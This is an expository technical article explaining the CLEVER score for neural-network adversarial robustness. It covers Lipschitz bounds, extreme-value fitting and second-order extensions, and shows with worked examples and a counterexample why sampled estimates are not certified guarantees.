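# Sampled Lipschitz estimates of neural network robustness: the CLEVER score and why it is not a certificate

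## Adversarial examples, Lipschitz constants and what a certificate proves

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a classifier gives a different answer. In images, the change can be too faint for a person to notice. Anyone using a classifier in a car or a medical scanner would like to know how much a given input can change before the classifier's answer changes. The CLEVER score, which Weng, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), estimates that amount for one input and one neural network. Its formula comes from a theorem that gives a guarantee, but CLEVER estimates one term from sampled gradients, so the score is not a guarantee.

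The study of these inputs began as a security question. Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade a trained classifier by solving a minimisation problem over changes to the input. Independently, Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and named such inputs adversarial examples, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) recount in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with built-in guarantees. Szegedy's group also offered a first explanation. They calculated a bound, called a Lipschitz constant, on how much each successive operation in the network could amplify a disturbance, and found that these bounds were very large.

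### Margins and the size of a change

A classifier takes a list of numbers x as input and returns a score, called a logit, for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest logit. A handwritten digit from MNIST has 784 numbers, a colour photograph from CIFAR-10 has 3,072, and the ImageNet photographs in the CLEVER experiments have 150,528.

Write f_c(x) for the logit of the predicted class and f_j(x) for the logit of some rival class. The margin is the difference between them:

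g(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x).

The network's answer can change only where its margin over some rival class has fallen to zero, so its robustness at x is the shortest distance x must move to reach such a point.

The size of a perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single input value, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of all the changes, ignoring sign. If every value in a CIFAR-10 image changes by 0.01, the perturbation has size 0.01 in ℓ∞, about 0.55 in ℓ2 and about 31 in ℓ1. A robustness claim is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the norm.

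The minimum distortion of an input is the size, in the chosen norm, of the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer on it. An attack is an algorithm that searches for adversarial examples, and the size of the perturbation it finds, called the attack distortion, is an upper bound on the minimum distortion. If an attack changes the answer with a perturbation of size 1.1, the minimum distortion is at most 1.1. If an attack finds nothing, adversarial examples may still exist, and a better search often finds them. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences published between 2018 and 2020 and found that attacks adapted to each defence could break all of them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) traces this cycle of proposed and broken defences over more than a decade.

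Computing the minimum distortion exactly is impractical for most networks. Most use ReLU units, which output max(0, u), and for ReLU networks the exact problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves it in time polynomial in the size of the network. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) notes that Reluplex, an exact solver from 2017, could need a few hours for one input to a network with 300 hidden units. The paper also proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the ℓ1 minimum distortion within a factor of 0.99 ln n, where n is the number of neurons. The practical alternative is to prove a lower bound, a distortion size below which no adversarial example exists.

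### The local Lipschitz constant

A limit on how fast the margin g can fall gives a lower bound. The local Lipschitz constant L is the steepest rate at which g can change within the ball of all inputs at most a distance R from x. It equals the largest value of |g(y) − g(z)| / ‖y − z‖ over all pairs of distinct points y and z in the ball.

For a differentiable margin, L equals the largest gradient norm in the ball, so defining it doesn't require comparing pairs of points. The gradient at a point lists the margin's slope in each input coordinate. Its norm must be the dual of the norm used to measure the perturbation.

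Suppose the gradient of the margin at some point is (3, −4). An ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can move each coordinate by up to ε. The margin rises most when the first coordinate goes up by ε and the second goes down by ε, a gain of 3ε + 4ε = 7ε. Seven is the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, so ℓ∞ perturbations pair with the ℓ1 norm. For an ℓ2 perturbation of size ε, the best move is along the gradient and gains 5ε. Five is the gradient's ℓ2 norm, so the ℓ2 norm is its own dual. In general, ℓp pairs with ℓq when 1/p + 1/q = 1.

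The steepest rate equals the largest gradient norm because a ball is convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. The margin therefore changes along the segment by at most the segment's length times the largest gradient norm in the ball. Conversely, a small enough step from the point of largest gradient, taken in the steepest direction, changes the margin at a rate as close as one likes to that norm. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a review by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), states the equality for convex domains.

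### The Lipschitz radius theorem

The theorem behind CLEVER goes back to Hein and Andriushchenko (2017). Their paper, *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, presented it as the first formal robustness guarantee specific to an individual input. The proof is a few lines long.

Let δ be any perturbation of size at most R. By the definition of L, the margin at x + δ differs from the margin at x by at most L‖δ‖. Therefore

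g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) − L‖δ‖.

The right-hand side is positive whenever ‖δ‖ is less than g(x)/L. So no perturbation smaller than both g(x)/L and R can bring the margin to zero. The safe size is

min { g(x)/L, R },

and its name here is the Lipschitz radius. It can never exceed the minimum distortion.

If the margin is 3 and the local Lipschitz constant L is 4 in a ball of radius R = 2, dividing the margin by L gives 0.75. This is less than R, so every perturbation smaller than 0.75 leaves the margin positive. The cap at R matters when the function is flatter. If L were 1, the division would give 3, but the guarantee would stop at 2 because L bounds the margin's rate of change only inside the ball, and the margin could drop at any rate beyond it.

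In a classifier with many classes, each rival class has its own margin and Lipschitz constant, and the guaranteed radius for the input is the smallest of the resulting radii. The smallest radius need not come from the runner-up class. A rival with a margin of 5 and a constant of 10 gives a radius of 0.5, which is smaller than the 0.75 from the runner-up.

R can be chosen freely. Shrinking the ball never increases L and may reduce it, which would raise the quotient, but it also lowers the cap. If the constant in the example drops to 3.2 when the radius shrinks from 2 to 1, the guarantee improves from 0.75 to about 0.94. At a radius of 0.5, the guarantee can be at most 0.5. Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem takes the maximum over all R, which they found by binary search in their experiments.

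Their proof is slightly longer than the one above. They write the change in each logit as an integral of the gradient along the segment from x to x + δ and bound the integral with Hölder's inequality, the general form of the dual-norm pairing. Weng and colleagues' argument is shorter because it starts directly from the Lipschitz property.

For a linear classifier the slope is the same everywhere, and the theorem's radius equals the minimum distortion. For other classifiers the radius is usually smaller than the minimum distortion, because the steepest slope in the ball may lie off the shortest path to an adversarial example. The size of the gap depends a good deal on whether L is local. A global constant, which covers every possible input, also gives a valid radius, but Hein and Andriushchenko point out that a good classifier should be nearly flat over large regions with sharp transitions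 between classes, and a global constant reflects only the transitions. On networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, they found that the radii guaranteed by a global constant averaged between 0.13 and 0.69 times those guaranteed by a proven bound on the local constant, depending on the data set and the training method.

### Networks that are not differentiable everywhere

Hein and Andriushchenko assumed that the logits are continuously differentiable and tested the theorem on networks with softplus units, a smoothed version of the ReLU. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so a ReLU network has no gradient at some inputs.

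Weng and colleagues closed this gap. Here L is the largest one-sided slope of the margin in any direction, and one-sided slopes exist even at kinks. Kinks occur only where a ReLU switches on or off, and the ReLUs have finitely many on/off combinations, so a straight line from x to x + δ crosses only finitely many kinks. On each piece between kinks, the margin is differentiable along the line and changes by at most L times the length of the piece. Adding these bounds gives the same inequality as before.

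*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) proves a more general version for every Lipschitz continuous function. Such a function has a gradient at almost every point. At a kink, the paper replaces the missing gradient with the limits of gradients at nearby smooth points and all weighted averages of those limits. It shows that L is the largest dual norm among all these vectors, including the gradients at smooth points. A weighted average never has a larger norm than the largest of the vectors averaged, so the gradients at smooth points are enough to determine L.

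Backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients, can return a wrong value at a kink. Jordan and Dimakis give the example 2x − max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which equals x and so has slope 1 everywhere, yet PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, computes a slope of 2 at x = 0. They also proved that the set of ReLU networks for which such errors can arise has measure zero in the space of weights, so a network with generic weights does not have the problem.

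### Certificates and soundness

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation below a stated size changes the classifier's answer on a given input. That size is a lower bound on the minimum distortion, and the distortion of any successful attack is an upper bound. In the running example, the certificate is 0.75 and the attack distortion is 1.1, so the minimum distortion is between those values.

The theorem yields a certificate only if the number in the denominator is at least the true local Lipschitz constant. Suppose the margin is g = 3 − 4t, where t is the distance moved, so the true constant is 4. Dividing by 8 gives a radius of 0.375, which is correct but smaller than the 0.75 that the true constant gives. Dividing by 2 gives a radius of 1.5, which is too large, because at t = 0.8 the margin is already −0.2 and the answer has changed. An underestimate does not always lead to a false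 claim, since the true minimum distortion may be much larger than the Lipschitz radius, but the theorem no longer rules one out.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verification algorithm sound if it never declares a false property true, and complete if it verifies every property that holds. A method that states a safe size is sound if that size is never too large, so a method that always answers zero is sound but useless. An attack can serve as a verifier if an input is declared robust whenever the attack finds no adversarial example. This verifier is complete because it never rejects a robust input, but it is unsound because it accepts a fragile input whenever the attack fails to find an adversarial example that exists.

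Brau and colleagues stress that even a sound certificate establishes stability, not correctness, so a classifier that is confidently wrong about an input will stay wrong within the certified distance. A network without a certificate may still be very hard to fool, because there may be no practical way to prove its robustness. The proofs also apply to a network computed with exact real numbers, while deployed networks use rounded arithmetic whose result can depend on the order of operations. Szász and colleagues exploited this difference to construct networks with hidden behaviour that only particular hardware or software settings trigger, and every verifier they tested failed to detect it.

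The remaining difficulty is to find a number that is provably at least L but not far above it. Multiplying the largest factors by which each layer can stretch its input gives a valid bound that is quick to compute, but for deep networks the resulting certified radius is often close to zero. Fast-Lip, one of the algorithms in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, proves a tighter upper bound on the local constant by tracking which ReLUs can switch on or off within the ball. Jordan and Dimakis showed that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can compute the constant exactly for ReLU networks in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, or even guarantee a rough approximation. The margin takes only one run of the network to compute, and the gradient at any single point takes one backward pass, so CLEVER estimates the denominator by sampling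 gradients.

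## How the CLEVER score is computed

Wood and Zhang (1996) estimated the Lipschitz constants of functions of one variable from samples in *Estimation of the Lipschitz constant of a function*. Their work was for global optimisation, where a limit on a function's slope lets an algorithm rule out whole regions without searching them. CLEVER keeps the statistical part of their method but changes what it samples.

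### From slopes to gradient norms

Wood and Zhang's procedure picks two random points y and z and computes the slope between them, |h(y) − h(z)| / |y − z|. It does this for many pairs, keeps the largest slope, and repeats the process many times to produce a list of largest slopes. No slope between two points can exceed the true Lipschitz constant, and most slopes in the list are below it. To estimate the constant from these slopes, the procedure fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the list. This distribution has a finite upper end and comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the maximum of many random draws. The fitted upper end, called the right endpoint, is the estimate of the Lipschitz constant.

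Control engineers still use the slope method, now for systems with several variables. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020) applies it to the error of a learned model of a system's motion, and *Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis* (2022) applies it to controllers designed from sampled behaviour. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, describe it as a way to obtain the constant their method needs to keep a learning system out of unsafe states. They add that the constant used must not be below the true value. The algorithm in *Planning with Learned Dynamics* also records the standard error of the fitted endpoint, which indicates how much the estimate might change with a new sample, whereas CLEVER uses only the fitted value.

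Weng and colleagues replaced the slope between two points with the gradient norm at one point, and they applied the method to functions with thousands of inputs. The change matters even for a linear margin. If its gradient has ℓ2 norm 1, its true Lipschitz constant is 1. In 3,072 dimensions, the line joining two random points is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so the slope between them is typically about 1/√3072, or 0.018. The gradient norm is 1 at every point, so one gradient gives the exact constant. Weng and colleagues ran the slope method as a baseline, and it performed poorly on image classifiers.

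### The algorithm

CLEVER stands for Cross-Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness. "Cross" refers to the margin, which combines the logits of two classes. The targeted version of the score measures robustness against one chosen rival class j. The user supplies the network, the input x, the perturbation norm ℓp, the ball radius R, the number of points per batch N_s and the number of batches N_b.

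1. Form the margin g = f_c − f_j from the logits, and find the exponent q of the dual norm.
2. Draw N_s points uniformly at random from the ball of radius R around x.
3. At each point, compute the gradient of g by backpropagation and take its ℓq norm.
4. Keep the largest of the N_s norms and discard the rest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are N_b batch maxima.
6. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the batch maxima by maximum likelihood, and take its right endpoint, written â.
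7. Return the score min { g(x)/â, R }.

Step 7 uses the Lipschitz radius formula with the estimate â in place of the true constant L. The margin and R are known exactly, so all the uncertainty in the score comes from â. Luo and colleagues describe the computation the same way as the original paper.

The untargeted score applies when the attacker accepts any wrong answer. It is the smallest of the scores computed for each of the other classes. An implementation could reuse the sampled points across classes, but it would still need a backward pass for every class at every point.

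CLEVER splits the samples into N_b batches, takes the largest gradient norm in each, and extrapolates from the spread of these maxima. The fit puts the endpoint close to the largest maxima if they cluster just below some value, and further away if they thin out gradually towards the top. Weng and colleagues object to simply using the largest gradient norm among all the samples because this might take a very large number of samples, and the gap between the result and the true maximum would be unknown.

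### The reverse Weibull distribution

The distribution gives the probability G(y) that a batch maximum is at most y:

G(y) = exp { −((a − y)/b)^k } for y < a, and G(y) = 1 for y ≥ a.

The location a is the right endpoint, which no batch maximum can exceed. The scale b sets how far below the endpoint the maxima typically lie. At y = a − b the formula gives 1/e for any k, so about 37% of maxima fall more than b below the endpoint.

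The shape k controls how quickly the maxima thin out near the endpoint. About 10% of them lie within b/10 of it when k = 1, 1% when k = 2, and one in 100,000 when k = 5. When k is large, the endpoint therefore lies well beyond anything a sample is likely to contain, and the fit has to extrapolate further.

Weng and colleagues chose the reverse Weibull family because extreme value theory allows only three limiting forms for the maximum of many independent draws, and it is the only one with a finite right endpoint. They assume that a network's gradient norms behave as the theory requires.

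The theory works as intended for h(x) = x² on the interval from 0 to 1, where the steepest slope, the true Lipschitz constant, is 2. The slope between two points y and z is y + z, so it comes within t of 2 only when both points are close to 1. For t up to 1, the probability of that is t²/2. With 100 pairs in a batch, the probability that the largest slope stays below 2 − t is (1 − t²/2)^100, which is close to exp(−50t²), a reverse Weibull distribution with location 2, scale 0.14 and shape 2. A typical batch maximum is about 1.87, and a good fit to many such maxima will put the location near 2.

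Maximum likelihood chooses the three parameters under which the observed maxima m₁, …, m_N are most probable. It maximises

N ln k − N k ln b + (k − 1) Σ ln(a − mᵢ) − Σ ((a − mᵢ)/b)^k.

An endpoint a below the largest observed maximum would make that observation impossible, so the fitted endpoint is never smaller than the largest sampled gradient norm. Compared with plain sampling, extrapolation can therefore only lower the score or leave it unchanged. When the shape parameter k is below 1, the likelihood grows without limit as a approaches the largest observation, so fitting software has to restrict k or look for a peak elsewhere.

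### A worked example

Return to the input with a margin of 3, a ball of radius R = 2 and a true local Lipschitz constant of 4, which gives a Lipschitz radius of 0.75. Suppose that CLEVER runs ten batches and gets these maxima:

3.29, 3.05, 3.44, 3.19, 3.54, 2.91, 3.34, 3.13, 3.39, 3.24.

The maximum likelihood fit has location 3.6, scale 0.4 and shape 2, after rounding. Dividing 3 by the location gives 0.83, which is the targeted score because it is less than R. Using the largest sampled norm, 3.54, instead of the fitted location would have given 0.85.

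The score is larger than the true Lipschitz radius. None of the ten batches reached the part of the ball where the slope is 4, and nothing in their maxima indicates that it exists. A different set of maxima could have raised the fitted endpoint to 4.4, giving a score of 0.68, which is below the Lipschitz radius. The score can therefore be too high or too low, and the fit does not show which.

The input's other rival has a margin of 5 and a Lipschitz radius of 0.5. If its fitted endpoint is 9.1, its targeted score is 0.55, which is also the untargeted score because it is the smaller of the two targeted scores.

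### The radius and the cap

The radius R sets both the size of the region that CLEVER samples and the maximum score. The table continues the example for the rival with a margin of 3, using an invented endpoint for each of the other radii.

| R | Fitted endpoint â | 3/â | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

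At R = 0.5, the score equals the cap. A score equal to R means only that the quotient was at least R, so an average that includes many such scores depends on the choice of R as much as on the network. At R = 5, the problem is instead that the fit includes steep slopes much further from x than the nearest adversarial example.

Hein and Andriushchenko take the best radius over all R, which is legitimate when the bound on L is proven, because every R then gives a valid certificate. With sampled estimates this is risky, because the R that gives the largest score may be the one where the fit underestimates L most.

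In high dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume lies near its surface. The share within distance r of the centre is (r/R)^d, where d is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072, so with R = 5 the share within 4.95 of the image is 0.99^3,072, or about 4 in 100 trillion. In practice, every sampled point therefore lies almost exactly at distance R, and a steep region close to the image goes unsampled however many batches the user runs. Unlike the true L, the estimate can fall when the ball grows, because a larger R moves the samples outwards to places where the margin may be flatter.

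Weng and colleagues used R = 5 in all their experiments. An ℓ2 perturbation of size 5, spread evenly over an image, changes each value much more in small images than in large ones, by about 0.18 on MNIST, 0.09 on CIFAR-10 and 0.013 on ImageNet. They treat 1 as the largest possible ℓ∞ distortion of an image, so a cap of 5 has no practical effect in that norm. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 5 also consists almost entirely of inputs that are not images, and the published algorithm has no step that excludes them.

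### Settings and running time

The other original settings were N_b = 500 and N_s = 1024, so scoring one image against one target class takes 512,000 gradients. Weng and colleagues timed a batch of 1,024 for three ImageNet networks on a single GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card of the time. The last two columns give their times multiplied by the number of batches.

| Network | Time per batch | 50 batches | 500 batches |
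|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 2.9 s | 2.4 min | 24 min |
| ResNet-50 | 5.0 s | 4.2 min | 42 min |
| Inception-v3 | 8.9 s | 7.4 min | 74 min |

These times are for one image and one target, and the ImageNet experiments used 100 images with three targets each. At 500 batches, that takes about 5 days for MobileNet and 15 days for Inception-v3 on one such card, for a single norm. An untargeted score on ImageNet would require a separate run for each of the 999 rival classes, or almost 17 days per image even for MobileNet. Weng and colleagues computed untargeted scores only for MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have ten classes. Current hardware is much faster, but the score still requires the same number of gradients.

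When Weng and colleagues varied the number of batches, N_b, from 50 to 500, the scores for most networks barely changed, and they concluded that 50 or 100 batches usually suffice. The exception was an MNIST network with bounded ReLU units, whose output has an upper limit. More batches improved the estimate for that network. They advise starting with a small N_b and doubling it until the score settles.

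If the score stops changing as batches are added, the fit has enough maxima to estimate its three parameters stably, but the estimated endpoint may still be far from L. The extra batches come from the same distribution over the same ball, and a steep region too small to hit in 50 batches is usually too small to hit in 500.

### The second-order score

The first-order score treats the margin as if it could fall at its steepest rate all the way from x. In a smooth network, the slope at x is known exactly and can only change gradually. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, used this fact to derive a second version of the score. (The paper's other extension, based on BPDA, is for networks with non-differentiable preprocessing.)

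The derivation starts from a Taylor expansion. If the margin is twice differentiable, then for any perturbation δ there is a point on the segment from x to x + δ, say x + sδ with s between 0 and 1, such that

g(x + δ) = g(x) + ∇g(x)·δ + ½ δᵀH(x + sδ)δ.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes from place to place. Let β be the dual norm of the gradient at x, and let M be the largest norm of the Hessian anywhere in the ball. The matrix norm here is the largest ℓq length that Hu can have when u has ℓp length 1. Hölder's inequality limits the gradient term to β‖δ‖ and the Hessian term to ½M‖δ‖², so

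g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) − β‖δ‖ − ½M‖δ‖².

The right-hand side is a quadratic in ‖δ‖, and it stays non-negative up to its positive root. The guaranteed radius is therefore

min { (−β + √(β² + 2M g(x))) / M, R }.

The paper's theorem uses the ℓp norm for the gradient term, but its proof correctly uses the dual ℓq norm. The two norms are the same for ℓ2 perturbations, so the misprint does not affect the experiments, which all use ℓ2.

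Suppose that in the running example the gradient at x has norm 2.5 and the Hessian norm is at most 0.75 in the ball of radius 2. The gradient norm in the ball is then at most 2.5 + 0.75 × 2 = 4, the constant used above. The first-order radius is 0.75, and the quadratic formula gives 1.04. The quadratic radius is larger because its bound on the gradient norm grows with distance from x, whereas the first-order formula uses the maximum of 4 throughout the ball.

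The second-order radius is sometimes the smaller of the two. If the Hessian norm reached 10 somewhere in the ball while the steepest slope was still 4, the formula would give only 0.56. Ignoring the cap, the second-order radius is larger exactly when g(x)/L is less than 2(L − β)/M. This is more likely when the margin is small, the slope at x is much gentler than the steepest slope in the ball, or the curvature is low.

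To turn this bound into a score, Weng and colleagues estimated M the way CLEVER estimates L. They sampled points in the ball, computed the Hessian norm at each, and fitted a reverse Weibull distribution to the batch maxima. In ℓ2 the Hessian norm is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Power iteration computes it by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix until the vector converges to the most stretched direction. Each sample therefore takes several passes through the network, whereas a first-order sample takes one gradient computation. The gradient norm β needs no sampling, but an underestimate of M still makes the radius too large, so the second-order score is not a certificate either.

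The method also needs smooth activation functions such as tanh, sigmoid or softplus. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its Hessian is zero wherever it exists. Sampling would give M = 0, and the formula would reduce to g(x)/β, as if the whole network were linear.

The test network, a seven-layer convolutional network with tanh units, classified 72.6% of CIFAR-10 validation images correctly. Both scores used 100 batches of 200 points. For each image, Weng and colleagues used three target classes: the runner-up, a random class and the class with the lowest predicted probability. They compared the scores with the distortions that the Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack found. This attack is a strong optimisation-based search for small perturbations.

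| Target class | Average first-order score | Average second-order score | Images where second-order is larger | Average attack distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.024 | 0.026 | 82% | 0.101 |
| Random | 0.049 | 0.036 | 24% | 0.264 |
| Least likely | 0.057 | 0.051 | 46% | 0.310 |

The second-order score did best against the runner-up, the class with the smallest margin, as expected from the rule above. But it did worse against random targets than against the least likely ones, so the pattern is not perfectly regular.

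The first-order and second-order scores have close averages, which Weng and colleagues take as a sign that the two agree, but they differ much more on single images. Where the second-order score was larger, the average difference was 44% to 68%, depending on the target. Where the first-order score was larger, it was 47% to 77%. Agreement would also be weak evidence that either score is right, because both come from the same kind of sampling in the same ball.

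The average scores are all about four to seven times smaller than the attack distortions. Valid lower bounds have to be below the distortions, but any small enough number would be too. The gap may come from loose bounds or from an attack that missed smaller perturbations, and these averages are not enough to tell which.

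## Theory: what a finite sample of gradients can prove

Both versions of the score depend on the largest value of a norm over a ball, but the computation evaluates that norm only at sampled points. The direction of the resulting error is clear before any curve fitting.

### The direction of the error

Let S be the largest gradient norm among the sampled points. The local Lipschitz constant L is the largest gradient norm anywhere in the ball, so S ≤ L. Dividing the margin by a smaller number gives a larger result, and therefore

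min { g(x)/S, R } ≥ min { g(x)/L, R }.

The radius computed from the sample is never below the Lipschitz radius. The two agree only if some sampled gradient has norm L or if the cap R applies to both. Further samples can only raise S, so they can only bring the sampled radius down towards the Lipschitz radius. Backpropagation can make errors at kinks, but a uniformly drawn point lands on a kink with probability zero. Jordan and Dimakis, in their comparison of estimators, accordingly label the largest gradient norm over random points a lower bound on L. They label CLEVER a heuristic, because its fitted endpoint can lie on either side of L.

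A radius above the Lipschitz radius may still be below the minimum distortion Δ. The margin falls from g(x) to zero over the distance Δ, so its average slope on the straight line from x to the nearest adversarial example is g(x)/Δ. If R is larger than Δ, the sampled radius is false only when g(x)/S exceeds Δ, which means that every sampled gradient norm is smaller than this average slope. If R is at most Δ, the sampled radius cannot be false because it is capped at R.

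Suppose the input with a margin of 3 and a Lipschitz constant of 4 has a minimum distortion Δ of 1. The average slope to the nearest adversarial example is then 3. A sampled maximum of 3.54 gives a radius of 0.85, which is larger than the Lipschitz radius of 0.75 but smaller than Δ. No perturbation smaller than 0.85 changes the answer, but the calculation doesn't prove this. A sampled maximum of 2.5 would give a radius of 1.2, which is too large because there is an adversarial example at distance 1. The user doesn't know Δ and so can't tell these cases apart from the sample. An attack can refute a score by finding an adversarial example at a distance smaller than the score.

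### A single-neuron counterexample

A network with one ReLU unit is enough to produce a false score. Let the input have 3,072 values, as a CIFAR-10 image does, and measure x from the input being scored, so that the input itself is at x = 0. Let u be a vector of ℓ2 length 1, and let the margin be

g(x) = 1 − 100·max(0, u·x − 0.5).

The margin is 1 wherever u·x is at most 0.5. Beyond that it falls with slope 100, so it reaches zero at u·x = 0.51. The shortest way there is a step of length 0.51 along u, so the minimum distortion is 0.51. If u has the same entry in every coordinate, this step changes each input value by about 0.009, or roughly two brightness levels on the 0–255 scale of a digital image.

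For a ball of radius R = 5, the local Lipschitz constant is 100 and the Lipschitz radius is 1/100 = 0.01. Whether CLEVER comes close to these figures depends on how often a random point lands in the steep region, where u·x is above 0.5. For a point drawn uniformly from the ball, u·x has mean 0 and standard deviation 5/√3,074, or about 0.09. The steep region starts 5.5 standard deviations above the mean and holds about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ of the ball's volume.

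With its original settings, CLEVER draws 512,000 points. The expected number that land in the steep region is 0.007, so with probability 99.3% they all miss it. Every sampled gradient is then zero, and so are all 500 batch maxima. A reverse Weibull fit to 500 identical numbers is degenerate, but any fitted endpoint up to 0.2 gives a score of 5, the cap. That score is almost ten times the minimum distortion and 500 times the Lipschitz radius.

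The sampling radius changes the outcome in an unexpected way:

| R | Steep share of the ball | Lipschitz radius | Radius from the largest sampled gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | about 10⁻¹⁹⁴ | 0.01 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.01 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.3% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

At R = 0.5 the ball stops just short of the steep region, and the result is a correct radius, close to the true 0.51. At R = 10 about 1,400 of the samples fall in the steep region, and the result is again safe, though very pessimistic. The radii in between, R = 1 and R = 5, give false results. A user who tried R = 0.5, 1 and 5 would get a score equal to its cap each time, which is also what a very robust network would produce.

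This network shows that no theorem can turn the sampled radius into a certificate for all ReLU networks, because such a theorem would have to cover this one. The network wasn't trained, and it doesn't show how often ordinary networks have such cliffs. A developer could also hide steep gradients on purpose, but in this example the geometry of the ball is enough to hide them.

### Where uniform samples fall

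In every norm, a ball's volume concentrates near its surface, and this effect grows with the number of dimensions d. Points within 99% of the radius from the center make up 0.04% of the volume for MNIST images (d = 784) and a fraction of about 10⁻⁶⁵⁷ for the ImageNet inputs (d = 150,528). In the CIFAR-10 case with R = 5, the closest of 512,000 uniform samples is typically about 4.98 from the input. The nearest adversarial example of the single-neuron network is 0.51 from the input, and the fraction of the ball's volume within that distance is about 10⁻³⁰⁴⁶.

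A sample at distance 5 has also moved very little along a fixed direction such as u, usually less than 0.2, because its displacement is spread over 3,072 coordinates. An attacker who moves 0.51 straight along u therefore gets further in that direction than nearly all the samples, with a perturbation a tenth as long.

In the single-neuron example, sampling closer to the input makes the problem worse. To reach the steep region, a point must extend at least a tenth of the radius in the direction u on a sphere of radius 5, but at least half the radius on a sphere of radius 1. The share of points that do so drops from about one in 70 million to about 10⁻¹⁹⁴.

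### What N samples prove without further assumptions

A sample does support one statement about the whole ball, whatever the network. Draw N points independently and uniformly, and let S be the largest gradient norm among them. Then, with confidence 1 − β, the share of the ball where the gradient norm exceeds S is at most

ln(1/β) / N.

The proof considers the points with the largest gradient norms that together fill a share ε of the ball's volume. If the gradient norm exceeds S on more than a share ε of the ball, then all N samples missed this set. One sample misses it with probability 1 − ε, so N independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^N, which is at most exp(−εN). Setting exp(−εN) equal to β gives ε = ln(1/β)/N.

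For N = 512,000, the share is 4.6/512,000, or about nine millionths, at 99% confidence and about six millionths at 95% confidence. Doubling N halves the share.

The bound holds in the single-neuron example, but the score is still wrong. The sampled maximum is zero, and the share of the ball with a larger gradient is 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, about 650 times smaller than the bound allows. CLEVER would need about 340 million samples for a 99% chance of hitting the steep region at least once. If the steep region began at u·x = 1, its share would be about 2 × 10⁻²⁹, and the same chance would take more than 10²⁹ samples.

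In high dimensions, a ball with nine millionths of the volume can also have a large radius. Centered on the input, such a ball has radius 4.98, almost the full radius of the region the score covers, and the bound allows the gradient norm to exceed S at every point inside it.

A small share gives no protection against an adversary because an adversary doesn't choose points at random. In the example, a random perturbation from the ball of radius 5 changes the answer about seven times in a billion. Someone who knows u can do it every time. The Lipschitz argument needs a limit on the slope along every straight line from x to a perturbed input, and a line has no volume at all in 3,072 dimensions, so a statement about volumes does not constrain any particular line. Nor does the bound limit how large the gradient can be in the exceptional region. (Sampling can support a certificate for a different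 object, a classifier that averages its answers over random noise, which is the idea of randomized smoothing.)

In *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models*, Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026) approximate a function of a probabilistic model's parameters from sampled settings, with an error margin that holds for all but a share ε of the settings. They call the guarantee statistical rather than pointwise, and note that covering every setting would take a further verification step. To bound the distance between the best value their optimiser finds and the true optimum, they add an explicit Lipschitz assumption. For CLEVER, the equivalent assumption would be a limit on how fast the network's gradient changes, which nobody has established by sampling the network.

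*Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) skips this step. It estimates the Lipschitz constant of an unknown system from the steepest slope between data points, after allowing for noise. It then cites a learning theory result with the same formula, N ≥ (1/ε) ln(1/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure, and concludes that with enough data the estimate is close to the true constant with high probability. The cited result limits how often a pair of points violates the estimated slope, but not by how much. *Functions with average smoothness* (2020) notes that a single pair of points can make the Lipschitz constant arbitrarily large even if the function is nearly constant everywhere else, so a rare violation can be very large.

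### How many samples would be enough

If the gradient cannot change too quickly, a sampled point does give information about its neighbours. Suppose the Hessian norm is at most M throughout the ball, as in the second-order score, and every point of the ball is within a distance r of some sample. Then moving from a sample to any other point raises the gradient norm by at most Mr, and

L ≤ S + Mr.

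This is a proven upper bound, so it would give a certificate. But N balls of radius r can cover a ball of radius R only if N·r^d is at least R^d, so r is at least R·N^(−1/d). For d = 3,072 and N = 512,000, that minimum is 0.996R, while a single gradient at the centre already achieves r = R. In the example with a gradient norm of 2.5 at the input, M = 0.75 and R = 2, the single gradient gives L ≤ 4. With a sampled maximum of 3.54, the 512,000 samples would give at best L ≤ 5.03, because the bound starts from the largest gradient norm found and r has hardly shrunk.

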